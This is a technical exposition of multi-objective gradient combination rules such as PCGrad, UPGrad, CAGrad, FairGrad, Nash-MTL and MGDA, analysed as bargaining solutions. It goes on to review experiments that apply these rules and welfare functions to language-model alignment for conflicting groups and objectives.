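The simplification worsens results only slightly on ordinary benchmarks. On the QM9 molecule dataset, the average drop relative to separate models was 71.8% with one step and 67.4% with ten, compared with 167.2% for averaging. Removing gradient length therefore accounts for about 96% of the improvement over averaging, and the further bargaining steps account for the rest. On the NYUv2 indoor photographs, the one-step version scored −4.1%, about the same as Nash-MTL, and took 819 minutes to train instead of 1,031.

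### Robot skills with distorted rewards

Murthy and colleagues also tested whether these rules still work when objectives are badly scaled. In MT10, the test with ten robot skills, they changed the reward r for a single skill. For reaching, they raised r to the fourth power and kept its sign. For opening a window they used eʳ, and for inserting a peg they used (5 + r)⁴. All three changes preserve the order of the rewards. The table gives the fraction of the ten skills that the robot performed successfully, averaged over ten runs.

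| Rule | Original rewards | Reaching changed | Window changed | Peg changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step DiBS-MTL | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| FAMO | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Averaging | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.97 | diverged | diverged | diverged |

FAMO uses the loss values to favour the task that is improving least. "Diverged" means training became so unstable that the simulator kept producing out-of-bounds errors and Murthy and colleagues could not collect results.

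DiBS-MTL did best under every distortion, though it still fell 19 percentage points with the peg reward. Its rise from 0.89 to 0.92 with the window reward could be due to chance. With the original rewards it did worse than Nash-MTL, so a developer who can scale the rewards sensibly has little reason to prefer it on this benchmark.

### Why Nash-MTL may have failed

In theory, Nash-MTL should withstand a transformed loss as well as DiBS-MTL does. If h is an increasing function, the gradient of h(ℓ_i) is h′(ℓ_i)·g_i, the old gradient times a positive number. Nash-MTL is scale-invariant, so its exact solution at that step doesn't change. Murthy and colleagues describe the Nash solution as vulnerable to such transformations, which is true of a single bargain over final losses, as in the x⁴ example, but not of a bargain over one small step. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, because Nash-MTL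 also depends on parameter space, through the limit on the length of the update.

Part of the explanation is that the experiment changed rewards, not losses. The robot's training includes a network, called the critic, that learns to predict future reward, and the critic's loss measures the error of those predictions. Changing the reward changes what the critic has to predict, so the new loss need not be an increasing function of the old one, as Murthy and colleagues acknowledge. When it isn't, neither rule's invariance applies, so invariance alone can't explain why DiBS-MTL kept working.

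Murthy and colleagues attribute the divergence to sensitivity to loss scaling, but they did not isolate the cause. Numerical error is a likely cause, though this is an inference. DiBS-MTL divides each gradient by its length, so no skill can contribute more than 1 to the sum. Nash-MTL finds its weights with an approximate solver. If one skill's gradient becomes a million times longer, its weight must shrink by the same factor, and the corresponding entry of GᵀG grows by a factor of 10¹². An error that would be negligible in an ordinary weight could then let that skill dominate the update. The official implementation also fixes the step length, so the steps would stay large even if their direction were wrong.

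A smaller test by Murthy and colleagues supports this reading. They trained two parameters on two losses, without a critic, and raised one loss to the fourth power, keeping its sign. DiBS-MTL reached the same solutions as before the change, while Nash-MTL's shifted in favour of the transformed loss. Near that loss's lowest value, about −20, the transformation multiplies its gradient by 4 × 20³ = 32,000. With two losses, the exact Nash-MTL and DiBS-MTL directions are the same, so the difference probably comes from how the implementation computes or applies the weights. If the solver is the cause, a developer could remove much of the risk by rescaling every gradient to length 1 before solving Nash-MTL's equations, which leaves their exact solution unchanged.

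## PCGrad, CAGrad, UPGrad and FairGrad, rules between the average and the worst-off

Averaging can harm a stakeholder with a short gradient, and MGDA can give up nearly all of A's possible gain for a small gain to B. The rules in this section fall between these two. PCGrad and UPGrad remove conflict from the gradients before adding them, CAGrad searches close to the average for a better update, and FairGrad has a setting that moves it from one extreme to the other. The table shows their results in the running example, along with those of DualProj, a relative of UPGrad.

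| Rule | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Weight on B's gradient relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 3.88 | −0.28 | 3.61 | 1.0 |
| DualProj | 3.46 | 0.00 | 3.46 | 2.0 |
| PCGrad and UPGrad | 3.02 | 0.19 | 3.21 | 2.7 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 2.92 | 0.23 | 3.15 | 2.8 |
| Nash-MTL (FairGrad, α = 1) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.0 |
| FairGrad, α = 2 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 2.04 | 4.9 |
| MGDA | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 6.0 |

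Every update in the table is a weighted sum of the two gradients. Averaging would produce the same update if the developer first multiplied B's loss by the number in the last column.

### PCGrad removes the opposing part

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It works as follows:

1. Take stakeholder i's gradient and compare it with another stakeholder's gradient g_j. If their dot product is negative, replace g_i with g_i − (g_i·g_j/|g_j|²)g_j, which is at right angles to g_j.
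2. Compare the result with the remaining stakeholders' gradients in random order, and correct it in the same way whenever there is a conflict.
3. Do this for every stakeholder, always comparing with the others' original gradients, and add up the results.

In the running example, PCGrad changes A's gradient from (4, 0) to (3, 1.73), which no longer affects B, and B's gradient from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), which no longer affects A. The sum of the two new gradients helps both stakeholders. In bargaining terms, PCGrad is a utilitarian rule in which each stakeholder must first drop the part of its demand that hurts another.

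Yu and colleagues designed PCGrad to make the total loss fall faster, not to make training fairer. They argued that averaging goes wrong when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss curves sharply. The developer then overestimates the improvement for the dominant task and underestimates the damage to the other. For two tasks, they proved that one PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than one averaging step under certain conditions. The running example meets the condition on conflict and length, but its gradients make the curvature condition impossible to satisfy, so the theorem doesn't favour PCGrad there.

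PCGrad stops when two gradients are exactly opposed, because each correction then removes the whole gradient. With the losses x² and (x − 1)², it would stay at x = 0.9 if it started there. Yu and colleagues reply that gradients estimated from small batches are almost never exactly opposed.

With three or more stakeholders, PCGrad can harm somebody even when everyone could gain, because a later correction can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. In their unified framework, Hu and colleagues give an example with the gradients (1, √3, 0.1), (−2, 0, 0.1) and (1, −√3, 0.1), which point in evenly spaced directions with a slight upward tilt. A step straight up gives everyone 0.1. If PCGrad corrects in the order listed, the gains are −1.30, 0.06 and 1.42. The three stakeholders are in identical positions, so only the order explains the difference. With random orders, PCGrad harms one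 of the three in three quarters of steps, and the expected gains are equal but tiny.

### UPGrad averages the best harmless updates

*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* introduced UPGrad to avoid this problem. UPGrad handles all conflicts at once rather than one at a time. It replaces each gradient with the nearest update that conflicts with no stakeholder's gradient, then averages the results. Any average of non-conflicting updates is also non-conflicting, so UPGrad harms no stakeholder to first order. In the spokes example, it gives each stakeholder 0.1. With two stakeholders, its update points in the same direction as PCGrad's.

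Among all updates of a given length that harm nobody, the best one for stakeholder i lies along i's projected gradient, and the length of that projection is i's gain per unit of step. In the running example, this gain is 3.46 for A and 0.87 for B. UPGrad combines the stakeholders' best harmless updates, weighting each by the gain it would bring that stakeholder. This resembles random dictatorship, in which a lottery decides who chooses the outcome, except that no one may choose an outcome that harms others.

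A's proposal counts four times as much as B's here. If both counted equally, the update would be the Nash solution, which lies halfway between the two proposals, 60 degrees from A's gradient.

DualProj reverses the order by averaging the gradients first and then projecting the average onto the non-conflicting set. This gives the largest sum of gains that harms nobody, so DualProj is the utilitarian solution with a veto for every stakeholder. In the running example, the veto protects B from a loss, but B gains nothing.

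To compute UPGrad, the developer solves one optimization problem for each stakeholder. Each problem has only as many unknowns as there are stakeholders, and solving it requires only the dot products between gradients.

UPGrad's inventors list three properties that they want from a rule, and UPGrad has all of them:

- It is *non-conflicting*.
- It is *linear under scaling*: if the developer multiplies one loss by ten, that stakeholder's contribution to the update becomes ten times as large.
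- It is *weighted*: the update is a weighted sum of the gradients, so none of its length goes into directions that affect nobody.

Averaging has the second and third properties, while MGDA and Nash-MTL have the first and third. The second, linearity under scaling, is nearly the opposite of scale invariance and makes sense only if the length of a gradient is meaningful. Because of this property, a satisfied stakeholder whose gradient has shrunk to zero contributes nothing to UPGrad's update, so UPGrad can keep making progress where MGDA stalls.

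The paper that introduced UPGrad reports a test in which every training image was a separate objective. The test used small image classifiers, trained on 1,024 images at a time from six datasets, with the step size tuned separately for each rule. On satellite photographs, UPGrad reached an accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 68.5% for averaging, 62.5% for MGDA and 60.8% for Nash-MTL. On the other five datasets, UPGrad and averaging were within half a percentage point of each other. The paper describes the conflict between images as moderate, so the test shows little about groups that want opposite things.

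### CAGrad stays near the average

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* takes the average gradient g₀ as its starting point. CAGrad considers every update within a distance c|g₀| of it, where c is a number that the developer chooses, and picks the one with the largest smallest gain. The solution has the form

Δ = g₀ + c|g₀|·g_w/|g_w|,

where g_w is a weighted average of the gradients that favours the stakeholders who would otherwise gain least.

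In the running example the average gradient has length 1.80, so with c = 0.5 the update may differ from it by up to 0.90. B gains least from every update in this range, so CAGrad adds a vector of length 0.90 in the direction of B's gradient. This increases the angle between the update and A's gradient from 14 to 43 degrees. CAGrad is the same as averaging at c = 0 and approaches MGDA as c grows. It is therefore a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, but bargaining theorists did not derive it from axioms.

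If c is below 1, the update points less than 90 degrees away from the average gradient. Small enough steps therefore reduce the average loss, and training converges to a stationary point of that loss. In the example with the losses x² and (x − 1)², CAGrad moves from x = 0.9 to 0.5, the same point that averaging reaches.

With this guarantee, CAGrad can still harm a stakeholder. With c = 0.5, the update can turn at most 30 degrees from the average, which may not be enough to reach the non-conflicting set. In the running example, B loses whenever c is below about 0.28. If the angle between the gradients were 150 degrees instead of 120, B would lose whenever c was below 0.78. When c is at least 1, CAGrad never harms anyone because a zero update is then allowed, but it can also stop at any Pareto stationary point.

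### FairGrad and the choice of α

Ban and Ji applied the α-fair family from communication networks to training. With u_i = g_i·Δ as stakeholder i's gain, FairGrad maximizes

Σ u_i^(1−α)/(1 − α),

over updates of limited length that harm nobody. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the logarithm of u_i takes its place.

The slope of each term is u_i^(−α), which is the value the rule places on a little more gain for stakeholder i. If A gains twice as much as B, an extra unit for B is worth 2^α times as much as one for A. As with Nash-MTL, the slope of the whole objective must point along the update, so Δ = Σw_i·g_i with weights w_i = u_i^(−α). Writing the gains in terms of the weights gives

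GᵀGw = w^(−1/α).

For α = 1 this is the equation for Nash-MTL. Ban and Ji solve it approximately with a standard least-squares routine.

The value of α determines which bargaining solution FairGrad produces:

- At α = 0 every unit of gain counts the same, so the objective is the utilitarian sum. With the ban on harm, the result is DualProj's update. Without it, the result is plain averaging.
- At α = 1 the result is the Nash solution.
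- At α = 2 it minimizes Σ1/u_i. In a network, 1/u_i is the time a user needs to send a file of fixed size. In training, it is roughly the number of such steps needed to lower a stakeholder's loss by one unit.
- As α goes to infinity, the smallest gain outweighs everything else, and the rule approaches MGDA. At α = 10, the gains in the running example are already 0.88 and 0.74.

Hu and colleagues describe the same family as power means. The power mean of K gains with exponent p is

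((1/K)·Σu_i^p)^(1/p).

The power mean with exponent p = 1 − α has the same best direction as FairGrad, because it rises exactly when FairGrad's objective does. Averaging, Nash-MTL and MGDA come from the arithmetic mean (p = 1), the geometric mean (p → 0) and the minimum (p → −∞), respectively. The harmonic mean (p = −1) gives FairGrad with α = 2. Capped MGDA also lies between MGDA and averaging, but does so by limiting the weight of any one gradient.

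### Why only α = 1 ignores units

Suppose the developer multiplies A's loss by k. When α is not 1, this multiplies A's term in FairGrad's objective by k^(1−α). Scaling the loss up therefore gives A more influence if α is below 1, as with averaging, and less if α is above 1, as with MGDA. The Nash solution, α = 1, is the only member of the family that the choice of units does not affect, because its terms are logarithms and k only adds a constant.

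The next table repeats the test from the earlier sections. Each cell gives A's gain and then B's, in the original units.

| Factor applied to A's loss | UPGrad | CAGrad, c = 0.5 | FairGrad, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.42, 0.02 | 3.42, 0.02 | 0.62, 0.78 |
| 1 | 3.02, 0.19 | 2.92, 0.23 | 1.40, 0.64 |
| 1/10 | 1.11, 0.69 | 1.45, 0.63 | 2.37, 0.40 |

A group that could scale its own loss would want to inflate it under UPGrad or CAGrad and shrink it under FairGrad with α = 2. UPGrad limits the damage by forbidding updates that harm any stakeholder, but a stakeholder can still gain almost nothing. Multiplying all the losses by the same factor doesn't change the direction of any of these updates, so the developer needs to know only how the stakeholders' units compare with each other.

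### Convergence cannot decide

Convergence guarantees may not help a developer choose between these rules. The theorem by Hu and colleagues that covers Nash-MTL applies to any update that is non-conflicting and lies in the convex hull of the gradients, as long as the losses are smooth and bounded below.

To prove this, let d = Σλ_i·g_i be such an update, with weights that add up to 1. The sum of everybody's gains is at least their weighted average, d·d = |d|², because no gain is negative and no weight exceeds 1. With a suitable step size, each step therefore lowers the total loss by at least a fixed multiple of |d|². The total loss can fall only by a limited amount, so the updates must shrink toward zero. The shortest vector in the hull is at least as short as d, so it shrinks toward zero too, and its length is zero exactly at Pareto stationary points.

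MGDA meets both conditions without changes. UPGrad, DualProj, FairGrad and Nash-MTL meet them once the developer rescales their weights. The proof holds even if the rule changes between steps, and in Hu and colleagues' tests, training that switched at random between four rules also converged. Averaging and CAGrad with c below 1 can harm stakeholders, but they reach stationary points of the average loss, which are also Pareto stationary. Only PCGrad with three or more stakeholders lacks a general guarantee.

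Many points are Pareto stationary, including some that serve one group very badly, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them training reaches. For convex losses, UPGrad's inventors proved a stronger result, that the losses converge to the Pareto front if the rule's weights stay bounded. Training then can't settle where one stakeholder could still improve without making another worse off, but the result doesn't determine where on the front it ends.

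### Benchmark results

Ban and Ji tested FairGrad on the 40 facial attributes of CelebA and the 11 molecular properties of QM9. The table shows the average drop in performance relative to a separate model for each task.

| Rule | CelebA | QM9 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 4.2% | 177.6% |
| PCGrad | 3.2% | 125.7% |
| CAGrad | 2.5% | 112.8% |
| MGDA | 14.9% | 120.5% |
| Nash-MTL | 2.8% | 62.0% |
| FairGrad | 0.4% | 57.9% |

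FairGrad had an advantage in this comparison because Ban and Ji searched for a good value of α, while Nash-MTL has no such setting. FairGrad's average on QM9 was good, but its error for electronic extent was more than four times that of a separate model. *SAMO* (2025) has since improved FairGrad's scores to −0.7% on CelebA and 53.0% on QM9 by combining it with a method that favours parameters around which the loss is flat.

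When Ban and Ji raised α from 1 to 10 on Cityscapes, the score for labelling objects fell from 75.9 to 62.8, while the relative error in estimating depth fell from 33.1 to 28.1. The average drop in performance was smallest at α = 2, but that is no reason to prefer the same trade-off between two groups of people.

The ranking again depends on the optimizer. On the same dataset, Zhou and colleagues found that with Adam, FairGrad did 4.2% worse on average than separate models, and CAGrad did 12.4% worse. With Muon, FairGrad did 6.0% worse, but CAGrad did 2.4% better. They suggest that Muon discards much of the magnitude information that FairGrad relies on.

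In Hu and colleagues' test on census data, DualProj beat Nash-MTL and MGDA on all three measures. UPGrad came second in accuracy, at 77.7%, but had the largest gap in how often the model recognized high earners, at 62.4 percentage points. Rescaling UPGrad's weights lowered the accuracy to 76.8% and the gap to 60.2 points, so part of the difference between rules comes from the length of their steps. Hu and colleagues meant the experiment to check their theory, not to rank the methods.

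### Which axioms each rule gives up

When they produce an update, all four rules are Pareto optimal for a single full-length step. Each rule gives every gradient a positive weight, so its update maximizes a weighted sum of gains, and no permitted update could improve one stakeholder's gain without reducing another's.

UPGrad, CAGrad and FairGrad also satisfy symmetry. PCGrad satisfies it for two stakeholders, but for more than two only on average over the random orders. Of the four, only FairGrad with α = 1 is scale invariant.

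FairGrad satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives at every α because it maximizes a fixed function of the gains, so removing outcomes it didn't choose doesn't change its choice. UPGrad and PCGrad violate this axiom even with two stakeholders. Suppose that, in the running example, A's gradient has an entry of 1.79 for one parameter and B's has an entry of −0.67. These cancel under UPGrad's weights, so the update doesn't change that parameter. If the developer freezes the parameter, the old update is still available, but UPGrad switches to one that gives A 3.16 instead of 3.02 and B 0.14 instead of 0.19. It switches because its choice depends on what each stakeholder could have had on its own, which freezing the parameter changed. CAGrad can fail in the same way because the region it searches depends on the length of the average gradient.

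None of the four rules satisfies strong monotonicity, which requires that adding options never leaves any stakeholder worse off. Suppose A and B have identical gradients, so both receive their best attainable gain. If the developer then unfreezes a parameter that affects only B's loss, all four rules use some of the update's limited length to change it. A therefore gains less than before, even though every earlier update is still available.

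## Experiments with language models trained for conflicting groups

The experiments described so far mostly used tasks such as labelling photographs or predicting the properties of molecules as objectives. Researchers have also tried these rules, and the welfare functions behind them, on language models. In an early example, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained models for a majority and a minority with different preferences.

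### One reward model for two groups

In standard RLHF, the developer trains a reward model on people's choices to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. If several groups' choices go into one dataset, the reward model learns an average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose four fifths of people prefer answer X to answer Y with probability 0.9, and the rest with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.74, which is 0.16 from the majority's figure and 0.64 from the minority's.

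Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a group that supplies a share η of the data, the parameters of the pooled reward model differ from those of the group's own reward model by at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where D limits the size of the features that the reward model uses and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. They call their result an impossibility theorem, because collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. It rules out serving everybody well with one pooled reward model, but a single language model could still learn from several reward models.

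The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps. It then trains the language model, at each step, for the group whose reward is currently lowest. Like the minimax training discussed earlier, this protects the group with the lowest reward level.

However, choices between answers can't establish those levels. If we add 5 to all of one group's scores, its reward model predicts the same choices, but a different group may count as worst off.

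The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier represented the 80% of users who wanted positive reviews, and a preference for shorter text represented the 20% who wanted concise ones. Training with a single reward model for both groups made the reviews positive but left them long. The max-min method made them both positive and short. The two wishes are compatible, so the test shows that pooling preferences can leave a minority's wishes unmet even when meeting them would do the majority little harm.

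The second experiment used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The table shows the results for one of three pairs of simulated groups. Accuracy is how often the single reward model predicted a group's choices, and the win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by the group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the original.

| Majority to minority in the data | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
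|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min method | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Even when the minority made up one third of the total, the reward model predicted its choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss would. The max-min method did well for both groups, but Chakraborty and colleagues describe training its reward models on an even mix of annotators, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. There the second group's advantage is 8 percentage points, and for the other two pairs it is 2 and 3 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance.

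The experiment also changed two things at once. The max-min method uses a separate reward model for each group and favours the group with the lowest reward. The comparison doesn't include training on the plain average of the two reward models, which would have shown how much each change contributed.

### Learning preferences before choosing a welfare function

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) separates estimating a reward function for each group from choosing an objective. Once the reward functions are estimated, the developer chooses a utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian objective, all of which belong to the family of power means described earlier. According to Zhong and colleagues, Bakker and colleagues had already used this family in 2022 to fine-tune a language model towards consensus among people who disagreed.

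In their opening example, half the population gives three options rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Every comparison between two options is tied in the pooled data, so a single reward model can't identify the middle option as a compromise. With separate rewards for each group, the middle option scores highest under both the Nash and egalitarian objectives. All three options still tie under the utilitarian objective, because each has a total reward of 1. Separating the groups therefore produces a compromise only if the welfare function favours one.

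The Nash objective needs a disagreement point, which Zhong and colleagues set by adding the same constant to every reward, large enough to make all of them positive. They acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. Suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of 1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4 each. The products are 0.10 and 0.16, so the equal policy scores higher. If we add 1 to every reward, the products become 2.20 and 1.96, and the unequal policy scores higher. As the constant grows, the Nash objective ranks policies more like the utilitarian one does. A developer who chooses the constant for mathematical convenience may therefore lose much of the protection that the Nash objective was meant to give worse-off groups.

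Their main theorems concern how much data this approach needs. The rewards depend on d features of an answer, but all M groups' rewards are assumed to lie in a shared space of only r dimensions. If each group supplies n comparisons, the squared error in a group's estimated reward is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

(r² + dr²/M)/n.

Learning each group's reward separately would give an error of about d/n. Sharing helps when there are many groups and r is small, because every group's data then helps identify the shared space. With only two or three groups, the bound is little or no better than for separate learning.

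The method allows for the remaining error by evaluating each policy under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. The guarantee is weakest if even one group's comparisons provide little information about the kinds of answers the best policy would give. It also depends on people reporting their preferences honestly.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness as the players

Most later experiments balanced different qualities of an answer rather than the preferences of different groups of people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B to be helpful and harmless, with one reward model for each quality. They compared ordinary MGDA with GAPO, a version that first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p.

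With p = 1, GAPO is MGDA applied to unit gradients, which gives the Nash solution for two objectives. With p = 2, the gains are proportional to the squared lengths of the gradients. When two gradients conflict, this gives the same direction as PCGrad and UPGrad, although the paper doesn't mention the connection. The experiment therefore compares three of the rules from the earlier sections. The scores come from the same reward models that guided the training.

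| Training | Gains in the running example | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 4.00, −0.50 | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −2.00, 1.00 | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 0.76, 0.76 | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 2.00, 0.50 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 3.02, 0.19 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

In the second column, helpfulness stands in for stakeholder A and harmlessness for stakeholder B. GAPO beat MGDA on both qualities, so ignoring gradient length improved both rather than trading one for the other. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, p = 1 did much better than p = 2.

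To save memory, Li and colleagues computed gradients for the last layer only, so the rules equalized gains only in that layer. A similar shortcut ruined Nash-MTL's results in the 2022 experiments. The table also has no row for a plain average. In a separate test with adjustable weights, a weighted sum of unit gradients beat a weighted sum of rewards when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

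The same person can want both qualities. The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, which would have frustrated nearly every user, including those who care about safety. Averaging the two scores is therefore a reasonable way to measure success here, but it would be a poor one if each score represented a different group's interests.

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, found much smaller differences. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. The four objectives were following instructions, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the best answers in the dataset, and the model's score was its wins minus its losses. On Gemma-2-2b, their method beat plain averaging by between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points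 on each objective. Their significance tests compared the methods with the original model, not with each other.

They suggest that the differences may be small because the gradients seldom conflict. The four datasets contain largely the same answers, and DPO pulls every objective towards the original model.

Their method also gives up MGDA's main guarantee. It divides each gradient by its loss, computes MGDA's weights from the scaled gradients, then applies those weights to the original gradients. In the earlier version of the running example where A's loss is 8 and B's is 0.5, A gets six sevenths of the weight, the share that MGDA gave to B. A then gains 4.00 and B loses 0.47, more than it loses under averaging. The update is therefore not a shared descent direction, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe the method as finding one. The change to MGDA does favour the stakeholder with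 the higher loss.

Researchers have adapted CAGrad and PCGrad in similar ways. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* reports that CAGrad can over-correct in language models, moving too far towards an objective the user gave little weight. Its method caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at the user's weight for that objective. For example, if the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, correction coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8 both become 0.2. But the method then rescales the correction to its original length, so the cap has no effect when the correction points entirely along one gradient, as in the running example. The paper reports better trade-offs than competing methods in tests of summarization and safety on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

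*CoCoA* (2026) uses a variant of PCGrad for cultural alignment. Its two main objectives concern how one model should answer with and without a cultural context, so neither represents the interests of a particular culture.

### Letting one preference lose for a time

*Beyond Compromise* proposes Pareto-Lenient Consensus, which allows harm to one preference so that training can cross a "valley" where that preference does worse before all the preferences do better. The method works on the advantages used in reinforcement learning, which estimate, for each preference, how much better or worse than expected a generated word makes the answer.

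If a word hurts one preference but helps the others on balance, the method multiplies the negative advantage by

2/(1 + e^(S/τ)),

where S is the weighted advantage for the others and τ is a setting that the developer chooses. The factor is 1 when S is zero and falls towards 0 as S grows, so the objection counts for less when the others gain more.

The factor doesn't depend on the size of the preference's loss. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weight, and a word has an advantage of 0.1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. Averaging gives −0.45, which discourages the word. With τ = 0.01, the method shrinks the harmlessness term to almost zero, and the total of about 0.05 encourages the word. The "dominant coalition" here is helpfulness alone, which gains a tenth of what harmlessness loses.

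The loss may also be permanent. The paper proves, under several assumptions, that training approaches an equilibrium at which no coalition can gain much by hurting somebody else. With two preferences, this requires both gradients to be close to zero. In the earlier example with losses x² and (x − 1)², no value of x meets that condition, because one stakeholder can always gain at the other's expense. The argument for a temporary sacrifice therefore applies to preferences that can eventually be reconciled. If the disagreement lasts, the method may keep overriding the losing stakeholder indefinitely.

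The preferences were again qualities: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, then had another language model rate its answers. Pareto-Lenient Consensus scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. Both scores were higher, as the theory of the valley predicts. Without the leniency, the method is similar to averaging, and its rewards were lower.

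The choice of τ can matter as much as the weights officially assigned to the preferences. In one test, τ = 0.01 gave scores of 0.97 for humour and 1.71 for helpfulness, while τ = 0.05 gave 1.69 and 0.83. The averages are nearly identical, so a developer who tuned τ for the best average would favour one preference over the other almost by accident.

### The same rules on different models

Whether a rule helps also depends on the language model. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine existing methods, including MGDA and Nash-MTL, on mathematics problems with three objectives: accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

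On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. On the slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, MGDA, Nash-MTL and most of the others improved all three qualities, while a fixed weighted sum still reduced accuracy. Testing only Qwen3-1.7B would therefore give a developer a good argument for the specialized rules, which the Qwen2.5-1.5B results do not support.

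The remaining method, PAMA, failed to learn on either model. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) introduced it as a version of MGDA efficient enough to train models with billions of parameters, and reported stable training in its tests. According to *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), those tests covered only two objectives at a time, such as writing longer and more positive film reviews.

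Lu and Jiang explain the loss of accuracy with a simple law. If training raises a combined score s, then for a small step of size η the expected reward r_m for objective m changes by about

η·Cov(r_m, s).

The covariance is positive if answers with higher combined scores tend to do better on objective m. Suppose a model gives either a long correct answer or a short, clear, wrong one. With equal weights on the three objectives, the correct answer scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. The covariance for accuracy is negative, and each step makes the wrong answer more likely.

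In principle, MGDA and Nash-MTL should prevent this, but their guarantees apply to exact gradients and very small steps. Reinforcement learning estimates the gradients from a limited number of sampled answers, and the optimizer then alters the update. These differences could plausibly explain the failure, though the comparison doesn't isolate their effects.

Lu and Jiang's method raises an objective's weight only when its covariance falls too low. On the mathematics problems, it increased final accuracy from 35.8% with fixed weights to 43.5%, but accuracy still fell by 10 percentage points from its peak.

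### Travellers who must share a plan

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, trained a model to plan trips for groups of travellers with different budgets, diets, mobility needs and interests. The travellers were written profiles, and software tools and language-model judges assessed how well a plan suited each traveller.

A common shortcut is to ask a judge to give the whole plan a single score. The judge then has to estimate how satisfied each traveller would be and decide how much each of them counts. Zheng and colleagues rewrote 60 plans in many ways without changing their content. In one case, discussing the travellers in a different order raised the score from 3.5 to 5.5. When they asked a judge to state how much weight it gave each traveller, the weights changed from one version to the next. These changes explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in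 scores, but mattered more when a plan served some travellers much better than others.

The DECOMPR method estimates each traveller's satisfaction separately and fixes the weights before evaluating any plan. Travellers whose needs are harder to meet get more weight. In the paper's example, a traveller with four firm requirements gets a weight of 0.67, one with two gets 0.24 and one with none gets 0.09. A plan with satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95 for these travellers, respectively, scores 0.55 overall, compared with 0.72 under equal weights.

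Zheng and colleagues took the idea from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but DECOMPR is a utilitarian rule. It maximizes a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the number and difficulty of people's requirements, so a large enough benefit to the other travellers can still outweigh a loss to the one who is hardest to please. Unlike the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it doesn't calculate what each traveller could have had alone or equalize the share of it that each receives.

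The team trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 6,000 requests and tested it on 650 new tasks.

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness | Fairness on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before reinforcement learning) | 6.17 | 48.1 | 37.7 |
| Judge's overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 | 35.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 6.31 | 46.6 | 35.9 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 | 36.5 |
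| DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.8 | 39.8 |

The three other rewards raised utility but made the plans less fair than before training, whereas DECOMPR improved both. The weights may not be the reason, because DECOMPR also measures satisfaction more reliably, for instance by checking facts with software. In a separate test, equal weights made the scores about as stable, but the team didn't train a model with them.

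In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-14B bargained during training. They took on opposing personas, such as one who wants to minimize cost and one who wants the best quality, and discussed a dilemma for up to seven rounds. If they reached no agreement, the reward was zero. Unlike with the rules for combining gradients, negotiations can actually fail in this training.

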